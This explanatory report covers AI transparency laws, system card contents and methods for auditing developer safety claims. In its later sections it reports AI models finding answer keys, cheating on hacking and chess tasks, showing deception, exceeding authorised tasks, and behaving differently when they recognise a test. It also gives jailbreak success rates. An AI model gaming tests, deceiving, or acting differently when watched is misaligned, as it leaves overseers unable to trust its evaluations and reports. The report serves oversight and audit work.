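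Illinois's governor signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its requirements for a published framework and annual independent audits start a year later. The clause on transparency reports has no later start date. Read literally, it applies from 2027, although large developers must then summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This gap should matter little for companies that already publish a framework for California. Illinois also requires the risk assessment summaries to be machine-readable, which would let outsiders compare many models without copying figures by hand.

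### The European model report

The EU requires developers to report far more, but mostly to officials. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have extra duties in Europe but none under the three state laws. The European Commission can already enforce these duties for new models, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

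A developer can meet the duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* describes the safety and security chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to cover five to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most capable models.

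A company that signs the code must give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, a model report by the time it puts a model on the market. In the report, the company must explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and say who influenced the decision to proceed. It must also describe its safety mechanisms and their limitations, and compare the risks with and without those mechanisms. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late, but the justification is still due on time.

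The company must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random choice prevents it from picking five refusals by a model that usually complied. But if a model gave a dangerous answer one time in five, all five examples would still look harmless about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

The public is entitled to much less. The company must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove commercially sensitive information. It need not publish a summary for a model as safe as one it has already assessed. Europeans may therefore learn more from the report the same company publishes for California.

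| Rules | Covers | Published at release | Sent to officials | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report, with risk summaries from large developers | Summaries of risks from internal use | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | The same | The same, plus a statement of owners and contacts every two years | 1 January 2027 |
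| SB 315 (Illinois) | The same | The same, with machine-readable risk summaries | The same, with a yearly statement | 1 January 2027 (framework from 1 January 2028) |
| Code of practice (EU) | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | A summary, where necessary | The full model report | 2 August 2025 (enforced from 2 August 2026) |

### What a useful system card contains

A developer can satisfy all three American laws with a card that gives readers very little information. A card is useful if a reader who distrusts the developer could use it to work out where the developer might be wrong.

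The model card should first identify the exact version tested. Developers keep training a model until shortly before release, so the model tested in May could differ noticeably from the one customers receive in July. If the versions differ, the card should explain what changed and which tests the developer repeated.

The card should then describe how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities, a process researchers call elicitation. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that nobody found the right way to ask. Readers need to know which tools the model had, how many attempts it got, how long specialists spent improving the instructions, and whether the safeguards were on, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it.

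Developers should also publish a range of uncertainty for each score and something to compare it with. A model's score of 40% on a biology test could be alarming if experts score 30%, but reassuring if they score 90%.

The company should publish how often each safety mechanism allows harmful requests and how often it blocks harmless ones. Both rates are necessary because a filter that blocks everything stops every harmful request but makes the model useless. For the same reason, the company should report both a catch rate and a false override rate for human overseers. If a filter lets through 2.3% of attempts to get round it, and attempts are independent, someone who tries 30 times has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.977³⁰). The company should therefore also publish how soon it notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

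"Outside experts tested the model" might describe three months of work on a version without safeguards, or a weekend with the ordinary chat window. A model card should name the testers and state how many working days they had, what access they were given and whether they could publish their findings without permission. Some outside testing does take place before release; METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, lists a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

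A company's internal use of a model is easy to overlook because it begins before the company publishes a model card. Employees may give a new model access to the company's own code and computers months before customers see it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers produce evidence on incidents involving their internal agents, whether those agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI. A model card could at least give the date internal use began, the permissions the model had, and any serious incidents.

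The most important part of the card explains how the results led to the decision to release the model. It should identify who made the decision, which results would have changed it, and who disagreed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, finds that these details are often unclear. It reports that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that outsiders cannot tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. If a company's leaders can overrule its safety staff, the company should disclose whether they did so.

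A company that builds a welfare system on a general-purpose model needs to know how often the model misreads a bank statement. A model card about weapons and cyberattacks won't include that information, so the company has to get it from the developer by contract or run its own test.

### One test reported badly and well

The most detailed guide to reporting a single test is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It sets out 28 criteria, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria cover the threat a test is about, how it was built and marked, how testers elicited the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with people, and the conclusions. At most 23 apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, with different criteria for tests marked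 by people and tests marked by a model. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion that applies.

Suppose a developer has tested whether its new model can help an amateur with virus experiments. It might write:

> Our model scored 34% on a test of laboratory skills, below the expert average of 38%. Outside experts also tested the model. With our safeguards in place, we consider it safe to release.

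Every factual statement here could be true. The same developer could instead report the same tests like this:

> The test measures whether the model can help someone with a science degree but no laboratory experience find out why a virus experiment failed. Our advisers consider such troubleshooting a major obstacle for amateurs. The test has 200 questions, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct option. A partly redacted question of average difficulty appears below. We tested version 4.2, which we are releasing, and a copy of it trained not to refuse. Two specialists spent 60 hours improving the instructions, and the model could search the web. The copy scored 47% on average over ten runs (95% interval 40% to 54%). The released version refused 60 questions, which we marked as wrong, and scored 34%. Thirty virologists averaged 38% on questions in their own fields. We decided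 before testing that only a score below 30% from the copy would rule out this ability, so we assume the model has it and rely on our filter. Paid testers got past the filter in 23 of 1,000 attempts, and the filter blocked four of 1,000 ordinary biology questions. An outside institute examined the copy for 12 working days and agreed that the model has the ability, but considered the filter too weak. Our chief executive approved the release six days after we received the final results. We will suspend access if testers get past the filter in more than 5% of attempts in any later month.

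The long version shows that the model probably has more knowledge than an expert, although the short version suggests it has less. The released model got 68 of 200 questions right (34%), but it answered only 140, so it was right on 49% of those it attempted. Its refusals lowered the score without removing the knowledge. If someone gets past the filter, the relevant figure is closer to 47%.

The long version also gives critics specific claims to dispute, which the short version does not. A biologist could object that 30 virologists are too few or that the questions are too easy. A security researcher could point out that if 23 in 1,000 attempts succeed, a patient attacker will still get through.

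Good reporting does not make a release safe. McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard assesses only the reporting, so a developer could score well while describing a poor test or a reckless decision. The imagined company above released its model against the outside institute's advice, and some readers will think the company was wrong to do so. The standard's first version also covers only question-and-answer tests. It doesn't cover trials of whether people accomplish more with a model's help, or attempts to break through safeguards, so the figures on the filter go beyond what the standard requires.

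### How much developers disclose

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all helped write STREAM, later applied the standard in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of the time, and the companies had written them before the standard existed. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave at least part of the required information. Individual tests were reported much less fully: the best-reported test met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly for Opus 4, and five of 19 for Gemini.

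No report met the other seven criteria. None included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a description of what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

An omission can mislead even when every number is correct. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting in which they only had to pick one right answer from a list. When the test's designers later required all the right answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier format had hidden an improvement. This was hardly concealment, since OpenAI had disclosed the format and the designers published their recommended method only after its report appeared. But the report didn't warn readers that the format might matter.

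Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had faced a harder format than the model on the virology test, so that comparison favors the model. Still, most readers would view the risk differently if they were told that the model was at least as good as an expert, rather than only that it was better than the developer's last model.

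Those reports are more than a year and a half old. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its own grades until 3 June 2026. Seven independent reviewers assigned the grades on a scale from A to F.

| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- |
| Z.ai | D | F |
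| Alibaba Cloud | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| Mistral | D- | F |

The grades for information sharing measure more than what companies publish about their models. Only two of the ten indicators concern technical specifications. Companies also earn marks for answering the institute's own survey, supporting safety regulation and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The institute campaigns on these issues, so a company could lose marks for disagreeing with it. The risk assessment grades, where no company scored above a C+, are more relevant here because they cover dangerous-capability tests, elicitation and outside testing.

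The index also found that frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if risks became too high. This shows a limit of the American laws. Because they require a company to follow its own framework, a strict framework creates a legal risk that a vague one avoids.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall is probably due to new questions and newly included companies. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose most of what the index covers and stay in business, though IBM does not compete to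 build the most capable models, where secrecy is most useful.

Safety disclosure is worse for agents than for models. The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 widely used agents and found that the developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and that 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Many of these agents run on a model with its own system card, but that card may not cover what happens once a company connects the model to email, files and payment systems.

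Some developers publish model cards late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, labelled it experimental and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a card in August.

SB 53 did not yet apply in any of these cases. Today, a large developer that published its report three weeks late would break the law if its model was new and above the threshold. But the companies could reuse their explanations as legal arguments. The law exempts models that a developer shares primarily to develop or evaluate them, and a company might argue that a public preview qualifies. It might also argue that a model needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which outsiders can rarely check because few companies publish the figure. California has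 asked its Department of Technology to recommend by January 2027 whether to update these definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

### What the public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

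The decision is good evidence that test results can lead a company to stop a release it has planned and paid for, but much weaker evidence about the tests. People outside the company learned the outcome and the general kind of fault. To judge whether the standard was strict, they would also need to know how often and in what situations the model deceived its users, what rate of deception OpenAI would have accepted, and how OpenAI's earlier models had done.

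SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model that a developer never releases. Under the European code, too, the model report is due when a company puts a model on the market. If OpenAI's staff kept using such a model, the company would send California a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The law therefore produces the most information about models that passed their developer's tests and very little about those that failed.

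This bias makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe version one time in ten. If a company tests five unsafe versions and releases the first to pass, it has a 41% chance of releasing one (1 − 0.9⁵). The versions of a real model resemble each other, so the true figure would differ, but a reader who sees only the successful test will overrate it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The natural place to report a shelved model's results is its successor's card, with both models' scores on the same tests and an explanation of what the company changed.

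A duty to publish failures might lead companies to run fewer tests, or to stop a test before it produced an embarrassing result. Limiting the duty to models that a company already planned to release would reduce that temptation but not remove it, since the company could avoid setting a release date.

### What developers may reasonably withhold

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A card that explained in detail how testers got past a filter would help others do the same. People can learn about weapons from detailed test questions, or discover a method that few had considered. Published questions may also end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the answers. A company may have spent a great deal on its methods for eliciting a model's abilities, and competitors would gladly copy them.

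Another objection is that reporting takes time, and safety teams often work to tight commercial schedules. This seems the weakest objection, because McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. A team that has run a test properly also already knows details such as how many questions it contained.

The case against secrecy is that companies choose which evidence to release about the safety of the products they sell. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. The same problem can arise even when AI developers are honest, because a team that wants to release its model may believe an unfavourable test is flawed and leave it out. Outsiders can correct such judgments only if they know the test took place.

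Much of what developers left out in 2025 was not dangerous to publish, including confidence intervals, the number of testers and the average score of human experts. Reed and colleagues could not find an example question from Anthropic's private 33-question test of knowledge about bioweapons, although OpenAI had previously published a redacted example from one of its own tests. A developer can also state which result would have changed its mind without revealing hazardous knowledge. Elicitation methods are harder to disclose because a full description could help competitors and attackers, but a developer could still publish the hours spent, the tools provided and the number of attempts.

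If some details are too hazardous to publish, STREAM suggests that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the model card. The developer then loses no marks for leaving the details out. Readers still can't check the details themselves, but they no longer have to rely only on the company's word.

Developers have more discretion under the American laws. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. In California nobody has to approve the redactions, so the company's view of what counts as a trade secret stands unless the attorney general challenges it. The attorney general would first need a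 reason to suspect that something important was missing.

Under the European code, the AI Office receives the report with only the redactions that national security laws require. This answers the objections about security and trade secrets well, provided that the office has enough experts to read it. In 2025, the leaders of the drafting group thought the office's safety unit should grow to 100 people. Even a well-staffed office can't help a hospital or a software company decide whether to build on a model, because neither may see the report.

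A developer could sensibly withhold methods and materials and publish results. In the invented virology entry, the developer can black out most of the example question, and readers can still compare the model's 47% with the experts' 38%. If the developer blacks out the 47%, readers have only the 34%.

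## Checking a disclosure against evidence

A developer that publishes a test score may have measured it badly, or tested a different version of the system from the one it sells. Publishing the score only gives other people something to check. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's SB 53, concludes that the state still needs to strengthen the testing and assessment that such checks depend on.

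### From a statement to a test

A checker starts by breaking the disclosure into claims that could each be false on their own. The welfare office states that four caseworkers read every "investigate" file before a letter goes out. That sentence contains three claims: four caseworkers do the reading, they read every such file, and they read it before the office sends the letter.

For each claim, the checker asks what they would see if it were false. For example, if some letters went out before they were reviewed, the postal log would show sending dates earlier than the review dates. The checker then picks whichever evidence would reveal the problem and is quickest to check, such as comparing two columns of dates for an hour instead of watching caseworkers for a week. Finally, the checker reports the result and lists the claims that nobody could test.

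A checker can rule out a lot of weak evidence by asking what they would expect to see if a claim were false. For example, a signed policy that requires review can't show whether an office does the reviews, because offices that ignore the policy have a signed copy too.

Some statements are too vague to test. "With our safeguards in place, we consider the model safe" doesn't predict anything a checker could look for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies don't make structured claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled methods of measurement, so the objection has less force against a claim about how often a filter fails. If a statement is vague, the checker can ask the company for a number or a condition,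 and report if it gives neither.

Claims that can be tested fall into four kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a checker might see if it were false | Method | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A process took place | "We finished the ethical review before buying the model." | A review dated after the contract | Dated records and interviews | Ordinary audit practice |
| Overseers | "Caseworkers catch half of the errors." | Most seeded errors pass unnoticed | Logs and seeded errors | Usable now, without a legal standard |
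| Model behaviour | "The filter fails in 1% of attempts." | Many more failures in a new test | Rerunning tests | Common, but weaker when models recognise tests |
| Identity | "We tested the version we sell." | The two versions answer differently | Signed records, secure hardware or cryptographic proof | Signed records usable now, the others mostly experimental |

### Claims that a process took place

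A checker compares the date of the office's ethical review with the date of the contract to see which came first. The final document may carry any date its author typed. Its version history, the meeting invitations and the consultant's invoice are better evidence because backdating all of them is much harder than backdating one document.

Interviews can show whether the review made any difference. The checker can ask two reviewers separately what they objected to and what changed as a result. If neither remembers an objection and the minutes record none, the review may have been a formality. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, similarly calls for auditors to read release checklists and decision records, and then ask staff in different jobs how the company really makes decisions.

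A process that happens thousands of times calls for a sample. Suppose reviews were missing from 5% of the office's 2,000 "investigate" files. A file drawn at random would then contain a review with probability 0.95, and 59 files would all contain one with probability

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If 5% of files lacked a review, the chance that a random sample of 59 would include none of them is less than 5%. A checker who draws 59 files at random and finds no missing review can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate of missing reviews is below 5%. At 12 minutes a file, the work takes about 12 hours.

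A rate below 5% could still mean almost 100 unreviewed files. To lower the limit to 1%, the checker would need to examine 299 files and find no missing reviews. If one of the 59 files lacks a review, the limit rises to about 7.8%, and the checker would have to extend the sample to 93 files without finding another to bring it back below 5%.

The calculation holds only if the checker, not a manager, draws the 59 files at random from a complete list. The checker can test whether the list is complete by comparing its length with the number of letters the office posted. A file that the office can't find should count as a missing review, because otherwise the office could improve its result by losing files.

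### When a log is good enough

A review entry in one of those files might read "14:02, recommendation approved, user 17", which shows that somebody clicked a button but not that they could have done anything else.

According to Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a log can be used to answer a factual yes-or-no question about particular events only if it classifies the events in the terms the law uses and records the relation between them on which the answer depends. For example, the answer to "Was a human able to intervene?" depends on whether someone had the authority to stop the action and enough time to use it. A plain list of actions, times and permissions contains neither fact. The office's log would also have to show that user 17 was an assigned overseer who could reverse recommendations that day, that they opened the file at 13:49, and that the letter left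 the queue at 16:00.

How events relate to each other matters more when AI agents are involved. In one of Janssen's examples, one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a business deal, and another to send messages to a trading desk. A log of either action alone shows nothing wrong, but there is a breach if information from the documents reached the traders. Only a log that records where the content of each message came from can show whether it did.

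Many organisations protect their logs so that any later change leaves a trace. This proves that nobody altered the 14:02 entry but adds no information to it. Recording more entries of the same type doesn't help much either. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but on Janssen's reading it does not expressly require these classifications and relations. On that reading, a provider could meet the logging duty and still leave the welfare office unable to prove that its caseworkers could intervene.

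Janssen presents the condition as necessary but not sufficient, since a log with all the right fields may still be incomplete or false. Janssen argues from logic and examples, and has designed an experiment in which three expert panels would judge the same cases from different kinds of log, but has not yet reported results. In practice, an investigator could fill some gaps from staff rotas and interviews, though this works much less well for a letter sent two years ago by someone who has since left than for one sent last month.

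### Claims about overseers

A checker can also use logs to detect misleading averages. The office reports that caseworkers spend an average of 12 minutes on each file. The average would be the same if they spent 20 seconds on half the files and 23 minutes and 40 seconds on the rest, so a checker should ask for the time spent on every file. The checker should also ask for a record of which documents the caseworker opened, because a file can stay on the screen while the caseworker is at lunch.

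A checker can test the claimed catch rate by repeating the seeded-error test. Suppose the office claims that caseworkers catch 50% of errors, and the checker places 60 new errors in their files. If caseworkers catch 24, the claim is still plausible, because a true rate of 50% would produce a result that low about 8% of the time. If they catch only 18, the claim is doubtful, because a result that low would occur less than once in 500 tests at that rate.

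Caseworkers who know a checker is coming will probably read more carefully that week. The checker can compare their reading times during the test with those from the months before the announcement. A rise from 3 minutes to 12 would mean the test had measured how caseworkers read during an audit rather than how they usually read.

### Rerunning a test

Suppose a model card claims that a safety filter fails in 1% of attempts. A checker makes 300 attempts and counts nine failures, when the claim predicts three. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of nine or more failures would be

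1 − Σ C(300, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0036

where the sum runs from k = 0 to 8 and C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of 300. Chance alone would produce that many failures less than once in 200 tries, so the checker can reject the 1% figure for the conditions of the retest. Six failures would have been much weaker evidence. That is also double the expected number, but chance would produce six or more about once in 12 tries.

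Nine failures don't prove that the developer was dishonest. If its 1% figure came from one failure in 100 attempts, its data were compatible with a true rate as high as 5.4%, and it merely reported a rough estimate as if it were precise. If the figure came from 20 failures in 2,000 attempts, the likely range was only 0.6% to 1.5%, and the two tests conflict. A different version, different settings or stricter marking could explain that conflict.

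To narrow down the cause, the checker can rerun the developer's original questions and then try new ones of the same difficulty. If the model fails both sets, that suggests the developer tested a different model or marked the answers differently. If it passes the original questions but fails the new ones, its training data may have included the originals.

The checker also has to examine what the model did, because a score counts every pass, however it was achieved. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. During a web research test, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

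Cheating can greatly change a model's test results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports the security company Dreadnode's audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's files. Explicit bans and a threat of automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

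Earlier audits had found far less cheating. One by NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3% of the logs from a similar test, and another found it in 3.4% of successful runs. These audits counted different things, so closer reading may not explain the whole gap. NIST now warns that people who evaluate models increasingly need to consider loopholes in their tasks.

### Whether the tested model is the deployed one

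A checker can rerun a test exactly and still learn nothing about the model customers use if that model is a later version than the one tested or runs with different instructions or filters.

The simplest safeguard is a signed record. The developer runs the model's file through a hash function, which produces a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. It then signs the string and the date with a digital key. A checker can compare the string for the tested model with the string for the running one. This method is inexpensive and well established, but the checker still has to trust that the developer computed the string from the file it runs. The record also doesn't cover filters and instructions unless the developer includes them.

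If there is no trustworthy record, a checker can send both models the same prompts and compare the patterns in their answers. Brundage and colleagues call such a pattern a statistical model signature. They expected audits that use these signatures to become practical in early to mid-2026. The method should detect a different model, but it could miss a change that affects only rare requests.

Secure hardware removes some of the need to trust the company. A chip with a protected area, called a secure enclave, can measure the software it is running and sign the result with a key built into the chip. The checker then has to trust the chip's maker. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined's software has been tested with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on NVIDIA chips with such enclaves, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

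Cryptographic proof would be the strongest evidence. In principle, a company could prove that a particular model produced an answer, or that a declared training run produced the model, without revealing the model. Brundage and colleagues include proofs of training and hardware checks among the methods for their two highest levels of assurance. In January 2026 they thought neither level was feasible yet, but that one might be ready in early 2027 and the other in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

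The welfare office can run a much simpler check by keeping 200 old applications and putting them through the model every month. If the model always gives the same answer to the same file, a single different recommendation shows that something has changed, and the office can ask the supplier what changed.

### What each kind of access can establish

How much a checker can test depends on what the company lets them see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries and read the answers. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers set during training), and can train the model further. Grey-box access covers some of the internals. Outside-the-box access covers surrounding information, such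 as documents, training data and the results of internal tests. Brundage and colleagues add interviews with staff.

| Access | What a checker can establish | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That the model fails on particular inputs, and how often it fails on a chosen test | Rare failures that nobody thought to look for, and the reason for a failure |
| Internals | Whether further training brings out a hidden ability, and whether attacks that use the internals succeed | Whether the company followed its own procedures |
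| Documents and staff | How the company trained and tested the model, and who approved it | How the model behaves, unless the checker can also run it |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit because they produce concrete evidence about the particular system. An auditor can repeat them easily and needs no theory of how the system works. If the welfare model flags a test applicant and then clears one who differs only in postcode, the office can't use its documentation to explain away the result.

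Casper and colleagues don't dispute this, but argue that queries are a poor basis for reassurance. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors mainly find the problems they thought to look for. An auditor who can only query the system also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions could correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

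An auditor with access to a model's internals can calculate which small changes to a request are most likely to defeat the safeguards, instead of guessing. They can also briefly train a copy of the model on a dangerous task. If the copy quickly becomes good at the task, the original model probably already had the ability and had only learned to refuse.

Companies have reasons to resist giving auditors direct access to their systems. Google argued to the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The risk that an auditor leaks a valuable model is a more serious objection. To address it, they suggest letting auditors run any analysis on the company's computers without being able to copy the weights. The law determines who can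 insist on such access.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on access, time and independence. Readers can use the scale to see how far an audit's conclusion depends on the company's own statements.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
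| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Carelessness, favourable results picked from many, and differences between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
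| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence in three weeks that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could report having reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. The AAL-2 conclusion is more useful for checking a disclosure because it directly concerns the company's claims.

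Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-1 was achievable when they wrote, and a few pilots had already taken place. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Nobody has tested the proposed scale by planting faults and counting how many each level finds. Some of the authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more demand for audits. Their descriptions of what each level can miss are still valuable, because they stop a company from presenting a three-week test as proof that it hides nothing.

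### Models that recognise a test

Even an auditor with excellent access may measure behaviour that appears only in tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests (413 transcripts) or from real use (333). They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best.

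The scores depended partly on choices by the researchers. Questions that worked well for showing one model's ability to recognise tests could work badly for another. How test-like a real transcript seemed also depended on which model had written it, enough to change the ranking. Li and colleagues corrected for both problems, but they measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether models think about it unprompted or change their behaviour.

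Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they reason that they are being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when they inserted such reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites this kind of effect, but also a study in which similar changes had little or no influence on the answers of open-weight models.

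*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of runs where it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may also have looked most like tests. In one run, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but still carried out the unsafe instruction.

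Recognising a test can have a small effect on a model's behaviour on average and still matter for a particular claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%. If recognising the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, far over the limit. Repeating the test would only measure the 5% more precisely, so the checker has to compare behaviour in settings that look like tests with behaviour in settings that look like ordinary use.

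Some conclusions hold whether or not the model knew it was being tested. For example, a model that produces working attack code in a test can produce such code. If the model knew about the test, claims about how often it misbehaves are less certain, especially claims that a bad behaviour stays below a limit.

Access to a model's internals helps in checking a disclosure, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of recognition on about 26% of the problems in a well-known coding test, compared with under 1% of real conversations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that refused to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

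The welfare office has an easier task, because when staff copy an old application in among the day's real ones, nothing marks it as a test.

### Gray Swan's tracker and the effort of the tester

A customer can consult tests that the developer didn't run. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. The tracker has results from 17 tests and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests and keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

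Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, which leaves wide margins of error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. The results are precise enough to separate it from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs, but hardly enough to rank it among models with similar scores. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. Because the test questions are private, outsiders can't judge whether they are fair.

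The company's figures from public competitions show that test results depend heavily on who does the testing. In one set of results, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break through models' safeguards. Of those attempts, 2.8% succeeded, and only 1,179 of the participants succeeded at least once. A company that had hired one of the other 3,329 could truthfully have reported that an outside tester failed to break through its safeguards. Readers therefore need to know how testers have done against other models, as well as how long they worked.

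A tester's wording matters as well as their skill. In a short forum post, *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) describes asking OpenAI's Astra model to play chess as a test of its "ability". The model secretly used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang defined ability as what the model could work out for itself, it used the program in none of five games. The sample is small, but the original 100% rate seems to have partly measured how the model interpreted an ambiguous rule. A checker who reports a rate of cheating should therefore publish the exact instruction that the model broke.

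### Changes after release

Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, the software around it or its users' behaviour can make a correct audit result misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

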